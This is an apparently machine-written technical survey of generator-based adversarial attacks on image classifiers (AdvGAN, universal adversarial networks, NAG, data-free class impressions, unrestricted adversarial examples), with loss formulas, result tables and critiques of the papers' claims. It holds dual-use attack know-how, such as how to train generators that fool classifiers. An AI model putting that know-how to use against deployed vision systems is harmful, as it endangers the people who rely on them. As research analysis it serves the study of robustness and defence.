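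| Access to the target | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients during training | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Dynamic distillation | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Static distillation | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the L∞ limit there was 8 out of 255. Static distillation worked well only against model C, which had the same architecture as the MNIST surrogate. The results for A and B are therefore more relevant to an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture.

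Dynamic distillation requires b to keep answering queries on new altered pictures throughout training, which success rates don't reflect. The owner of b could interrupt the distillation by limiting or monitoring queries.

### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers defended with adversarial training. They assumed the attacker did not know about the defence, so they trained the generator against the original classifier and tested its adversarial examples on the adversarially trained one. The attack success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

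AdvGAN beat both FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack in 14 of Xiao and colleagues' 15 comparisons, but they did not include PGD. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later did, and PGD beat AdvGAN in 7 of 12 comparisons. Against one defended MNIST classifier, PGD succeeded 20.6% of the time and AdvGAN 8.0%. AdvGAN's advantage in the original 15 comparisons seems to have depended partly on which per-image attacks Xiao and colleagues chose.

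AdvGAN's best-known result is first place in a public contest, which the abstract reports "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the attacked classifier's accuracy, not the attack's success rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to alter the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, by at most 0.3 per pixel, to fool an adversarially trained classifier with secret weights. The runner-up, which ran PGD against three similar classifiers, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.54%, so AdvGAN won by 78 pictures.

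In the white-box setting, AdvGAN reduced the accuracy of a companion classifier with public weights to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for the better of two PGD runs. Much of that lead probably came from a weak version of PGD. After the organisers released the secret weights of the other classifier, their own PGD attack with 100 steps and 50 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.62%, and by 2021 the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%. The two classifiers differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a thorough per-image search evidently comes close to AdvGAN's result.

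### Changing what the generator reads

Later variants kept the discriminator but changed the generator's input. In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the picture with a noise vector and features from the target classifier's last convolutional layer. The generator turns these into a complete altered picture instead of a perturbation. They reasoned that these features are more sensitive to adversarial changes than pixels are, and that the generator no longer needs its own feature-extraction layers.

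Mangla and colleagues report success rates of 97.2% and 99.9% for AdvGAN++ on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, against 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. The comparison favours AdvGAN++, which accepts any wrong label, whereas the AdvGAN figures are for targeted attacks. AdvGAN++ also relies on an L2 penalty to keep the altered picture close to the original, and they report no fixed limit on the change in their experiments. An attacker must run each new picture through part of the target classifier, which gives up the main convenience of AdvGAN's semi-whitebox setting. Merrigan and Smeaton describe another variant for faces, PcAdvGAN, which instead encodes segments of the picture by their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

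In *AI-GAN*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave the generator the target class as well as the picture. One generator can then produce attacks for every class, whereas AdvGAN would need ten generators for CIFAR-10. They also gave the discriminator a second task, recovering the correct label of altered pictures, and trained it on PGD examples to make it harder to fool. The generator has to push both the target classifier and the discriminator's classifier towards the target class.

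Bai and colleagues' single generator did about as well as separate AdvGANs. It reached 95.4% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 95.8% on the wide ResNet, compared with the 94.7% and 99.3% that Xiao and colleagues reported for AdvGAN. (Bai and colleagues' own table swaps the two AdvGAN figures.) It also averaged 92.9% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Bai and colleagues changed the generator's input, its pretraining and the discriminator together, so these results don't isolate the benefit of a tougher discriminator. The class input has proved the more lasting idea, and researchers are still working on its form. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, represents the target class as a two-dimensional array instead of the list of numbers that an earlier generator took from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

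## Universal adversarial networks

The noise-driven generator that Hayes and Danezis call a universal adversarial network (UAN) takes only 100 random numbers as input, whereas AdvGAN and its variants use at least some features of each picture they attack. Hayes and Danezis also trained UANs with the random numbers held fixed, which allows a test of whether the randomness strengthens the attack.

### The loss and the growing scale

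Take a picture x that the classifier originally labels c, and write q for the class probabilities it gives the altered picture. For each picture and noise vector z, the loss is

$$L=\max\Big(\log q_c-\max_{i\neq c}\log q_i,\;-\kappa\Big)+\alpha\,\|\omega\,G(z)\|$$

The first term is the fooling loss, which measures how far the original label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels. κ sets how far another label's score must exceed the original's before the loss stops decreasing. Hayes and Danezis set κ to zero, so a picture stops contributing to the fooling loss once its label changes, as in AdvGAN. The second term is a norm penalty with weight α. For a targeted attack, the first term becomes AdvGAN's margin, computed on log-probabilities.

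The loss uses logarithms because a trained classifier often gives one class almost all the probability. If the original label has 0.999 and its closest rival 0.0005, a perturbation that raises the rival tenfold, to 0.005, reduces the difference between the two probabilities only from 0.9985 to 0.9895, but reduces the difference between their logarithms from 7.6 to 5.3. Hayes and Danezis adapted this part of the loss from *ZOO* (2017), a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's output probabilities. Softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, which is the margin Carlini and Wagner used.

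The factor ω controls the perturbation's size. Hayes and Danezis start it at about a tenth of ε/‖G(z)‖, the largest value the budget allows, and raise it whenever the training loss stalls. Training therefore first pushes G toward patterns that work even when faint. They report no run that starts at the maximum, so the benefit of the gradual increase is unknown.

*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) contrasts this design with that of Poursaeed and colleagues, who use a fixed scaling factor. How much the norm penalty contributes is unclear. If the program rescales every output to a set fraction of ε, the perturbation's norm equals that fraction of ε whatever G's weights are, so the penalty is constant and has no gradient. The penalty can influence G only if ω stays fixed between increases. Its weight is also uncertain. The paper gives α as 4.0, but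 the sample ImageNet command in *Code for Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* sets a norm weight of 0.00001.

### Error rates against the iterative attack

Hayes and Danezis compared UANs with the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, limiting both to 4% of a typical picture's norm. These are the error rates on pictures that neither attack used in training:

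| Target classifier | UAN, L∞ | Iterative, L∞ | UAN, L2 | Iterative, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 66.6% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.0% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

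UANs outperform the earlier methods under L∞, by 7 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 3.3 on ImageNet. Under L2, the iterative attack does better in four of the six comparisons, so the paper's claim that UANs "consistently outperform" the earlier methods holds only for L∞. The iterative algorithm always computes the smallest additional perturbation in L2, even when the budget is in L∞, which is one likely reason it does worse under L∞.

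The ImageNet figures also depend on which pictures are counted, because an error rate over all pictures includes many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The code's sample command limits the pictures to those the classifier already labels correctly, which would avoid this, but the paper doesn't say whether its tables use the same restriction.

Targeted attacks were harder, with success rates from 44.7% to 73.4% on the three ImageNet classifiers when the targets were golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. The golf ball perturbations contained a visible golf ball texture, similar to the piece of a soccer ball in Baluja and Fischer's nearly constant perturbations.

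Two other groups published generators for universal perturbations within days of the first UAN paper, and Hayes and Danezis added a comparison on ImageNet under L∞. On VGG-19, they list 84.6% for the UAN, 80.1% for Poursaeed and colleagues and 83.8% for *NAG*. On Inception v1, the figures are 80.9%, 79.2% and 90.4%. They copied their rivals' numbers from the other papers, having failed to obtain NAG's code or reproduce its results, and the numbers don't measure quite the same thing:

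- Poursaeed and colleagues obtained their 79.2% on Inception v3, not v1. The UAN scored 77.1% on v3, so the ranking there is reversed.
- Both rivals report fooling rates on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Hayes and Danezis trained on 40,000 of those pictures and report error rates on the other 10,000.
- NAG's figures are averages over 100 perturbations, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on VGG-19. The UAN's lead there is 0.8 points.

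NAG's 9.5-point lead on Inception v1 is probably too large for these differences to explain fully. The comparison gives no good reason to prefer the UAN to either of the other methods.

### Fixed noise against fresh noise

To test whether producing many perturbations weakens the attack, Hayes and Danezis trained UANs in two ways against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, under the L∞ limit. They either drew new noise vectors throughout training or kept the same z, which makes the UAN a fixed-noise generator.

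| Target classifier | Fixed z | Fresh z |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| DenseNet | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Fresh noise was 0.5 points ahead on VGG-19, and 0.8 and 1.0 points behind on the other two. With 10,000 test pictures, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of pictures alone. The paper gives only one figure per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and the differences are too small to favour either method.

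Hayes and Danezis conclude that a UAN can output many perturbations without losing accuracy. It doesn't gain accuracy either, because the average success over noise vectors z cannot exceed that of the best single z. For example, if four noise vectors give perturbations that succeed on 62%, 65%, 67% and 70% of pictures, the generator averages 66%, while an attacker who uses only the fourth perturbation gets 70%.

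The argument applies only to what a trained generator can achieve. During training, fresh noise might still help G find better perturbations than it would with a fixed z, much as random restarts help PGD. The experiment tests this and shows no sign of such a benefit on these three classifiers.

Variety does help an attacker who can test many perturbations on spare images and keep the best one. If the fooling rates of NAG's perturbations for VGG-19 follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 6 percentage points. Hayes and Danezis don't report how much success varies from one z to another, so it is unknown how much this would help with a UAN.

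The near-equal scores could also mean that G hardly uses z. Nothing in the UAN's loss rewards different outputs for different noise, which is why NAG adds a diversity loss. To check for variety, Hayes and Danezis compared perturbations from pairs of noise vectors while training a UAN to attack VGG-19 on ImageNet. The perturbations' structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, never rose above 0.8, while the mean squared difference kept growing. The growing difference is weak evidence of variety, because it also rises when two perturbations get stronger without becoming less alike. The similarity score shows that the outputs were not identical, though Hayes and Danezis describe the similarity as high.

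Separate runs of the iterative attack may give more variety. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five perturbations for one classifier by reshuffling the training images, and no pair had a normalised inner product above 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each perturbation required a new run, whereas a trained UAN produces one in a single forward pass.

### Training on fewer pictures

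All these UANs were trained on a large training set. Hayes and Danezis also trained UANs on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set, with ResNet-101 as the target. Training on 50 pictures, five from each class, gave an error rate of 17.1% on new pictures. Training on 10,000 pictures, 20% of the set, gave 80.2%, compared with 85.1% for the full set.

They then report "no significant difference in error rates" between training on many pictures and on few. Their numbers contradict this unless "few" means 10,000 pictures. ResNet-101 misclassifies 6.25% of unaltered pictures, so the UAN trained on 50 pictures may have added only about 11 points to the error rate. A more defensible conclusion is that the first 10,000 training pictures raise the error rate a great deal and the next 40,000 add about 5 points.

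Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a small set of pictures is enough to produce a perturbation that works on new ones. Their iterative attack used only 500 ImageNet pictures, fewer than one per class, and fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. To explain this, they computed, for each of many pictures, the smallest perturbation that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and found that these perturbations point in strongly related directions. A random perturbation built from the 100 most important directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new pictures, while an unrestricted random one of the same L2 norm fooled it on 10%. A generator that finds some of these shared directions from a small sample can therefore fool the classifier on pictures outside that sample.

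### Twenty rounds against a retrained classifier

The averaging argument assumes that the classifier stays fixed. If its owner can respond, varying the perturbation may help the attacker more. Suppose the owner can make the classifier resist perturbation A or perturbation B, but not both, and that each always works unless resisted. An attacker who always uses A fails once the classifier resists A, while one who picks between A and B at random still succeeds half the time.

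Hayes and Danezis tested adversarial training as a defence against UANs, using VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. They trained a UAN against the classifier, retrained the classifier on the UAN's adversarial examples, trained a new UAN against the retrained classifier, and continued for 20 rounds. They reasoned that if adversarial training were an effective defence against universal perturbations, the error rate on adversarial examples should tend towards zero.

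In every round, the retrained classifier labelled nearly all of the current UAN's examples correctly, so those examples were not varied enough to keep fooling it. The next UAN, however, succeeded against the retrained classifier. Attack success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, after which neither the UAN nor the classifier improved further. Success started at about 67%, so it ended at roughly 50% if the drop is relative, or 42% if it is in percentage points.

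A retrained generator keeps succeeding because it trains against a classifier that can no longer adapt. The classifier learns to handle the previous UAN's perturbations, but its weights are then frozen while the new UAN uses their gradients to find remaining weaknesses. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017), whose procedure Hayes and Danezis followed, had reported the same pattern on MNIST with FGSM in place of a generator. With perturbations limited to 0.2 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, retraining cut the classifier's error on the first attack's examples from 93.3% to 1.1%. When FGSM was recomputed for the retrained classifier, the error was 81.6%. A second retraining reduced the error on these new examples, but the error on the first attack's examples rose back to 90.4%.

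After 80 rounds, the classifier had become robust to FGSM, and a newly computed FGSM attack caused only 13.1% errors. But when Hamm and Mehra trained a generator against the same classifier, using a generator that received each picture and its correct label, the error rate was 100%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had also tried retraining, using a pool of ten directly optimised perturbations per round. The fooling rate against the VGG-F classifier fell from 93.7% to 76.2% after the first round, rose to 80.0% after the second, and never fell below 76.2% in later rounds. Ten perturbations per round were evidently not varied enough to train a stronger defence.

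A defender can do better by keeping the old perturbations. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) treat ordinary adversarial training as a response to only the most recent attack, and instead train the classifier on all the universal perturbations computed so far. Keeping them takes little storage because each one is a single image. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 16 out of 255, this gave robustness to a newly computed universal perturbation, while adversarial training on per-image attacks gave none. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy under attack at a limit of 8 almost matched accuracy on unaltered images. Pérolat and colleagues used only directly optimised perturbations. Given Hamm and Mehra's result, the classifier should also withstand a newly trained generator before it is called robust to universal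 perturbations in general.

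## NAG and its diversity loss

In *NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation), Konda Reddy Mopuri and three colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science trained a noise-driven generator with an added reward for variety. They wanted it to model the whole distribution of universal perturbations for a classifier, whereas earlier methods found one perturbation at a time.

### Why a fooling loss allows collapse

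A noise-driven generator collapses when it returns the same pattern for every z. A fooling loss alone permits this, since varied perturbations cannot on average achieve a lower loss than the best single one. G can also easily produce a constant output by shrinking the weights that multiply z towards zero and forming the pattern from its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

NAG's fooling loss for one picture is

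$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c)$$

where c is the label of the unaltered picture and q'_c is the probability that the classifier still gives that label after the attack. The loss is 4.6 when q'_c is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is zero.

Minimising log q'_c, the negative cross-entropy, would also lower q'_c, but NAG's loss concentrates on pictures where G has not yet fooled the classifier. The derivative with respect to the original label's logit is q'_c for NAG's loss and 1 − q'_c for the negative cross-entropy. On a picture to which the classifier still gives the original label with 99% confidence, these derivatives are 0.99 and 0.01.

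The diversity loss compares the effects of two perturbations on the same picture:

$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f^i(x_n+\delta_n),\,f^i(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

B is the number of images in the batch, δ_n′ is another perturbation from that batch, and fⁱ is the output of the classifier's i-th layer. In the main experiments, that layer is the softmax and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. G is trained to minimise L_f + λL_d, with λ set to 1. The loss has no norm penalty because G's last layer applies tanh and multiplies by 10, which keeps every value of the perturbation between −10 and 10.

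### A batch of three pictures

Suppose the classifier knows three classes and the batch contains a cat, a dog and a bird. The numbers here are invented.

1. G turns three noise vectors into perturbations δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃.
2. In the clean pass, the classifier labels the unaltered pictures, which fixes c for each one.
3. In the perturbed pass, it receives cat + δ₁, dog + δ₂ and bird + δ₃. These outputs determine the fooling loss.
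4. In the shuffled pass, the pictures stay in order but each gets a different perturbation: cat + δ₂, dog + δ₃ and bird + δ₁. Comparing these outputs with those from step 3 gives the diversity loss.

| Picture | Perturbed pass (cat, dog, bird) | Shuffled pass (cat, dog, bird) | Fooling loss | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
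| Bird | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |

Summed over the batch, the fooling loss is 1.24 and the diversity loss is −0.75, for a total of 0.49. The cat contributes most to diversity because δ₁ turns it into a dog and δ₂ turns it into a bird. The bird contributes nothing because δ₃ and δ₁ both turn it into a cat, regardless of how different the two perturbations look. If G had collapsed, the last column would contain only zeros.

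Avoiding total collapse improves this loss far more than adding variety beyond that. If G produces K patterns equally often, and these send each picture to entirely different labels, two random draws differ with probability 1 − 1/K. The average distance is then 0.5 for two patterns, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, so going from ten patterns to a hundred improves the loss by only 0.09 per picture.

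### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Mopuri's team trained a separate generator against each of seven ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training pictures and an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255. Each generator takes ten random numbers. Versions with 50 or 100 had similar fooling rates but less visible variety. The table gives the average fooling rate of 100 perturbations from each generator on the 50,000 validation pictures, beside the rate that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for their iterative attack:

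| Target classifier | NAG (± standard deviation) | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% ± 1.8 | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% ± 1.6 | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% ± 1.6 | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% ± 2.8 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% ± 2.5 | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% ± 2.7 | not tested |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% ± 2.7 | 84.0% |

The paper's headline averages, 65.68% for NAG and 57.66% for the iterative attack, also include attacks on classifiers not used in training. NAG's average covers pairs of training and target classifiers that involve ResNet-50, for which the iterative attack has no figures. On the 36 pairs with figures for both methods, NAG averages 66.9%, so the paper slightly understates NAG's lead. That lead is about 4 points when the target is the classifier used in training and 10 points otherwise. The iterative attack does better on only three of the 36 pairs, all with perturbations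 computed on VGG-16.

Weng and colleagues later optimised perturbations directly, with the negative cross-entropy and the same L∞ limit, and reached 96.2% on VGG-16, 94.7% on VGG-19 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. They used 20,000 training pictures where NAG used 10,000, but that probably explains only part of their 19-point lead over NAG on VGG-16. NAG's own lead in the table seems to come largely from the weakness of the iterative attack, so it doesn't show that a generator is a better way to find universal perturbations.

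The number of training pictures mattered a great deal for NAG. Against ResNet-152, the fooling rate rose steadily, as did transfer to three other classifiers:

| Training pictures | ResNet-152 | Average on three others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.54% | 39.46% |
| 2,000 | 73.19% | 45.12% |
| 4,000 | 78.18% | 51.87% |
| 10,000 | 87.24% | 62.94% |
| 50,000 | 91.16% | 67.45% |

One generator can also attack several classifiers at once. Mopuri's team trained a single G on the summed losses for all seven classifiers, and its perturbations averaged 80.1% across them. The paper compares this with 72.6%, the best average across all seven for a generator trained on one classifier. The comparison favors the joint generator, which had trained on every classifier in the test. Seven separate generators, each attacking its own classifier, average 88.0%, about 8 points higher than the joint generator, but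 the joint generator produces single perturbations that work on all seven.

### The price of variety

To see how the two losses trade off, Mopuri's team trained three generators against ResNet-50 with different values of λ. They measured variety by counting how many labels it takes to cover 95% of the classifier's predictions on the altered pictures:

| Weight λ on diversity | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
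|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 percentage points and added 62 labels. Raising it further to 10 lowered the fooling rate by another 10.4 points and added only another 33 labels.

The formulas suggest why the last step reduced fooling so much. Cosine distance can't exceed 1, so the diversity loss can lower the total loss by at most λ per picture. If both losses are averages over the batch, the fooling loss reaches λ when the original label keeps a probability of 1 − e^(−λ), which is 10% for λ = 0.1, 63% for λ = 1 and 99.995% for λ = 10. At the highest weight, a perturbation that fails almost completely on a picture can still lower the total loss if another perturbation produces a very different output.

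Weng and colleagues describe the diversity loss as a way to increase the fooling rate and transfer. The fooling rates in the table contradict the first claim, and Mopuri's team did not report how λ affects transfer. They also did not report a run with λ = 0, so it is unknown whether their generator would have collapsed without the diversity loss. Hayes and Danezis's UAN, which has no such term, did not collapse completely.

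### Does the label count measure variety?

The number of labels is a poor measure of how varied a generator's perturbations are. A generator that has collapsed to a single perturbation scores 190 if that perturbation spreads pictures evenly over 200 labels. Another generator might produce ten unrelated perturbations, each sending every picture to one label that differs from the other perturbations' labels. It would score only 10, even though its perturbations are more varied and its diversity loss would be much lower.

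The count also rises when the attack fails, because unfooled pictures keep their original labels, which are spread over all 1,000 classes. A perturbation of zero would get one of the highest possible scores. This affects the comparison of weights, because 23.7% of the pictures kept their labels at λ = 10, compared with 11.0% at λ = 0.1. Each class has 50 validation pictures, or 0.1% of the total. Even if all the predictions that the count ignores came from unfooled pictures, the remaining unfooled pictures would have at least about 187 different labels at λ = 10 and 60 at λ = 0.1. These minimums differ by more than the 95 labels by which the count rose, so the apparent gain in variety could come entirely from failed attacks.

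On VGG-F, *NAG* reports 257 labels, against 173 for the iterative attack. The two fooling rates are nearly equal, so failed attacks can't explain the difference. But the 257 comes from averaging the label counts of ten perturbations, and the paper doesn't specify how many perturbations the 173 covers. If it covers only one, pooling could explain some of the gap.

A more informative measure would be the number of different wrong labels one picture receives under different perturbations. The paper gives one example, in which GoogLeNet assigned a picture four different labels under four perturbations. It also shows sample perturbations that look more varied than those of the iterative attack.

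### Moving between noise vectors

Mopuri's team also tested G by choosing two noise vectors and generating perturbations at ten points on the line between them. The patterns changed gradually. In one series for GoogLeNet, circles faded into curtain-like folds and then into waves. The fooling rate stayed high throughout for both GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

The gradual change is expected, since a small change in z generally makes a small change in a network's output. The steady fooling rate is more informative because it shows that G had learned a connected range of effective perturbations, at least along the lines tested.

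NAG finds a family of universal perturbations, but it falls well short of modelling their whole distribution. Its generator, G, has ten inputs, so its outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions in a space of 150,528 pixel values. The loss also doesn't specify how often each perturbation should appear. GAN training compares generated pictures with real ones, but NAG has no sample of universal perturbations to compare its outputs with.

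### Training without photographs

NAG needs images to test its perturbations on during training. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) replaces these with class impressions, which are images extracted from the target classifier. The attacker still needs the classifier's weights.

A class impression starts as random pixels, which gradient steps change to raise the logit of a chosen class. Maximising the softmax probability instead gives poor pictures, because that probability can rise simply when the other logits fall. Small random rotations, crops, colour changes and added noise during optimisation keep the result from depending on exact pixel positions. Optimisation stops when the classifier's confidence reaches a random value between 55% and 99%, so the collection includes both easy and difficult examples. Ten impressions for each of the 1,000 classes make a training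 set of 10,000.

They then train a generator with almost the same architecture and losses as NAG, again with λ = 1. The natural comparisons are with NAG itself and with Fast Feature Fool, an earlier attack that directly optimises a perturbation to increase activations throughout the classifier and also needs no pictures:

| Target classifier | Fast Feature Fool | Class impressions | NAG with photographs | Loss relative to NAG |
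|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 1.7 points |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 89.0% | 96.4% | 7.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 75.3% | 90.4% | 15.1 |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 71.6% | 77.6% | 6.0 |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 72.8% | 83.8% | 10.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 60.7% | 87.2% | 26.5 |

Training on class impressions gives a fooling rate about 20 points higher on average than Fast Feature Fool. Mopuri and colleagues report that having no data lowers the fooling rate by 8 points, but they measured this against the iterative attack. Compared with NAG, which differs from their method in little besides the training images, the average drop is 11.3 points. The drop is largest on ResNet-152, where training on 10,000 class impressions worked about as well as training on 1,000 photographs.

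Transfer suffered less. Against classifiers not used in training, the perturbations averaged 56.1%, compared with 52.3% for the iterative attack and 62.6% for NAG.

*Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) improved the substitute pictures. A class impression pushes the classifier towards certainty about one class, while a data impression is made to produce a mixture of probabilities in which similar classes, such as cat and dog, tend to have similar scores. Switching to data impressions raised the fooling rate from 90.2% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, from 91.3% to 96.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and from 91.1% to 96.5% on MNIST. The MNIST figures are surprisingly high for a limit of 10 out of 255, given that AdvGAN's limit on the same digits was about 77.

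An attacker without the original training pictures can often use other photographs. Weng and colleagues optimised perturbations directly on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested them on ImageNet. With a loss based on cosine similarity, the fooling rate on VGG-19 was 96.4% when they trained on COCO and 96.3% when they trained on ImageNet. With a margin loss, the rates were 80.3% for COCO and 88.7% for ImageNet. Class impressions are therefore most useful when no remotely suitable pictures are available. Research on data-free attacks has also continued without this generator. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) compares its method with six earlier data-free attacks, but not with *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*.

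### Later evidence on variety

*NAG* justifies its diversity loss partly by claiming that repeated runs of the iterative attack produce very similar perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded the opposite because the inner products between their perturbations were small. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) supports NAG's claim, arguing that inner products between pixel values may be the wrong measure and that separately computed perturbations probably contain much the same signal.

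Experiments by Park and colleagues make this plausible. They computed perturbations that target one class at a time and found that these still worked to some extent after being shifted across the image. Shifting a perturbation can make its inner product with the original very small, even though both contain the same motif, such as a bird's head. Repeated runs for one target class gave perturbations that looked alike. Park and colleagues then added a penalty, similar to NAG's diversity loss, that pushed apart the classifier's internal responses to different perturbations. The resulting perturbations still contained the same motifs, but in different positions.

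They obtained more variety by changing the target. They trained a classifier to distinguish kinds of bird, then computed a separate perturbation for each kind and got recognisably different patterns, including a chicken's outline and an ostrich's neck. NAG has more freedom than a targeted attack because its perturbations can push the same picture towards different wrong labels, and its softmax-based diversity loss rewards this. The same loss would hinder a targeted attack, where every successful perturbation has to produce the same label. Generators that take both a picture and noise also use diversity terms, and their designers likewise have to choose what those terms should make different.

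Defences offer indirect evidence about how unusual NAG's perturbations are. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) found that a defence trained only on perturbations from the iterative attack also worked against NAG's, so the two methods' perturbations must disturb the classifier in partly similar ways, even if they look different. However, when Mopuri and colleagues retrained a classifier for two passes through the data on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, their generator's success rate fell only from 75.3% to 62.5%. A generator that had collapsed to one pattern would probably have been easier to defend against, though two passes may have been too few.

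## Generators that make whole adversarial images from noise

NAG and the UAN turn noise into a perturbation, which the attacker then adds to a real image. A generator can also turn noise into an entire image. A handwritten digit made this way has no original to compare it with, so there is no perturbation δ to measure or bound.

### Images that nobody has labelled

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of the set

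$$A=\{x\in O:\ o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's label, o(x) is the label people would give, and O is the set of images that look realistic to people. The definition includes ordinary adversarial examples and even unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong. In their example of a threat, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one, with different lettering or a different size, that drivers would recognise and a classifier would not.

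The attacker cannot be sure of the correct label o(x) for a newly generated image, knowing only which class the generator was meant to produce. A slightly altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, because it is almost the same picture. But if a generator meant to produce a 3 makes an image that looks more like an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is correct.

### Searching the noise of a fixed GAN

Song and colleagues start by training an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator g takes a class label y along with the noise z. It also includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of an image. They then freeze every network and search for a z whose image the target classifier f labels as some wrong class t. The search minimises

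$$-\log f_t(g(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-r,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c_y(g(z,y))$$

where f_t and c_y are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to t and y, m is the length of z, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The first term is the fooling loss. The second keeps each entry of z within about r of a random starting vector z⁰, because otherwise the search might reach the same image from every start. The third rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the intended class.

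Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that the target classifier labels "8". With invented numbers, one search goes like this:

1. The attacker draws z⁰ at random, and g turns it into an ordinary 3. The target classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.02, so the fooling loss is 3.9.
2. Backpropagation carries the derivatives through both classifiers and the generator to z. An optimiser changes z and leaves all the weights alone.
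3. After a few hundred such steps, the image is a slightly different 3. The target classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.6, while the auxiliary classifier still gives "3" a probability of 0.9.

Each new image needs a new z⁰ and a new search, so this method uses a generator without the speed that is usually the reason to train one.

To explain why a small change in z can be enough, Song and colleagues apply the weighted-sum argument from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to the entries of z. The argument is weaker here because a noise vector has far fewer entries than an image has pixels.

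Five online workers labeled each image as a digit or "N/A", and the majority vote was taken as the true label. On real MNIST digits, these votes matched the correct label 99.6% of the time. The first targets were two certified classifiers, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. The stronger one is guaranteed to misclassify at most 5.8% of the MNIST test images when each pixel changes by no more than 0.1.

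People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the generated images that fooled one certified classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the other. Since every image in the sample had already fooled the classifier, these figures, which the paper calls success rates, measure how often the generator drew the intended digit. For the digit 1, the rates were 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the supposed 1s that fooled the classifiers did not look like 1s to most of the people who labeled them.

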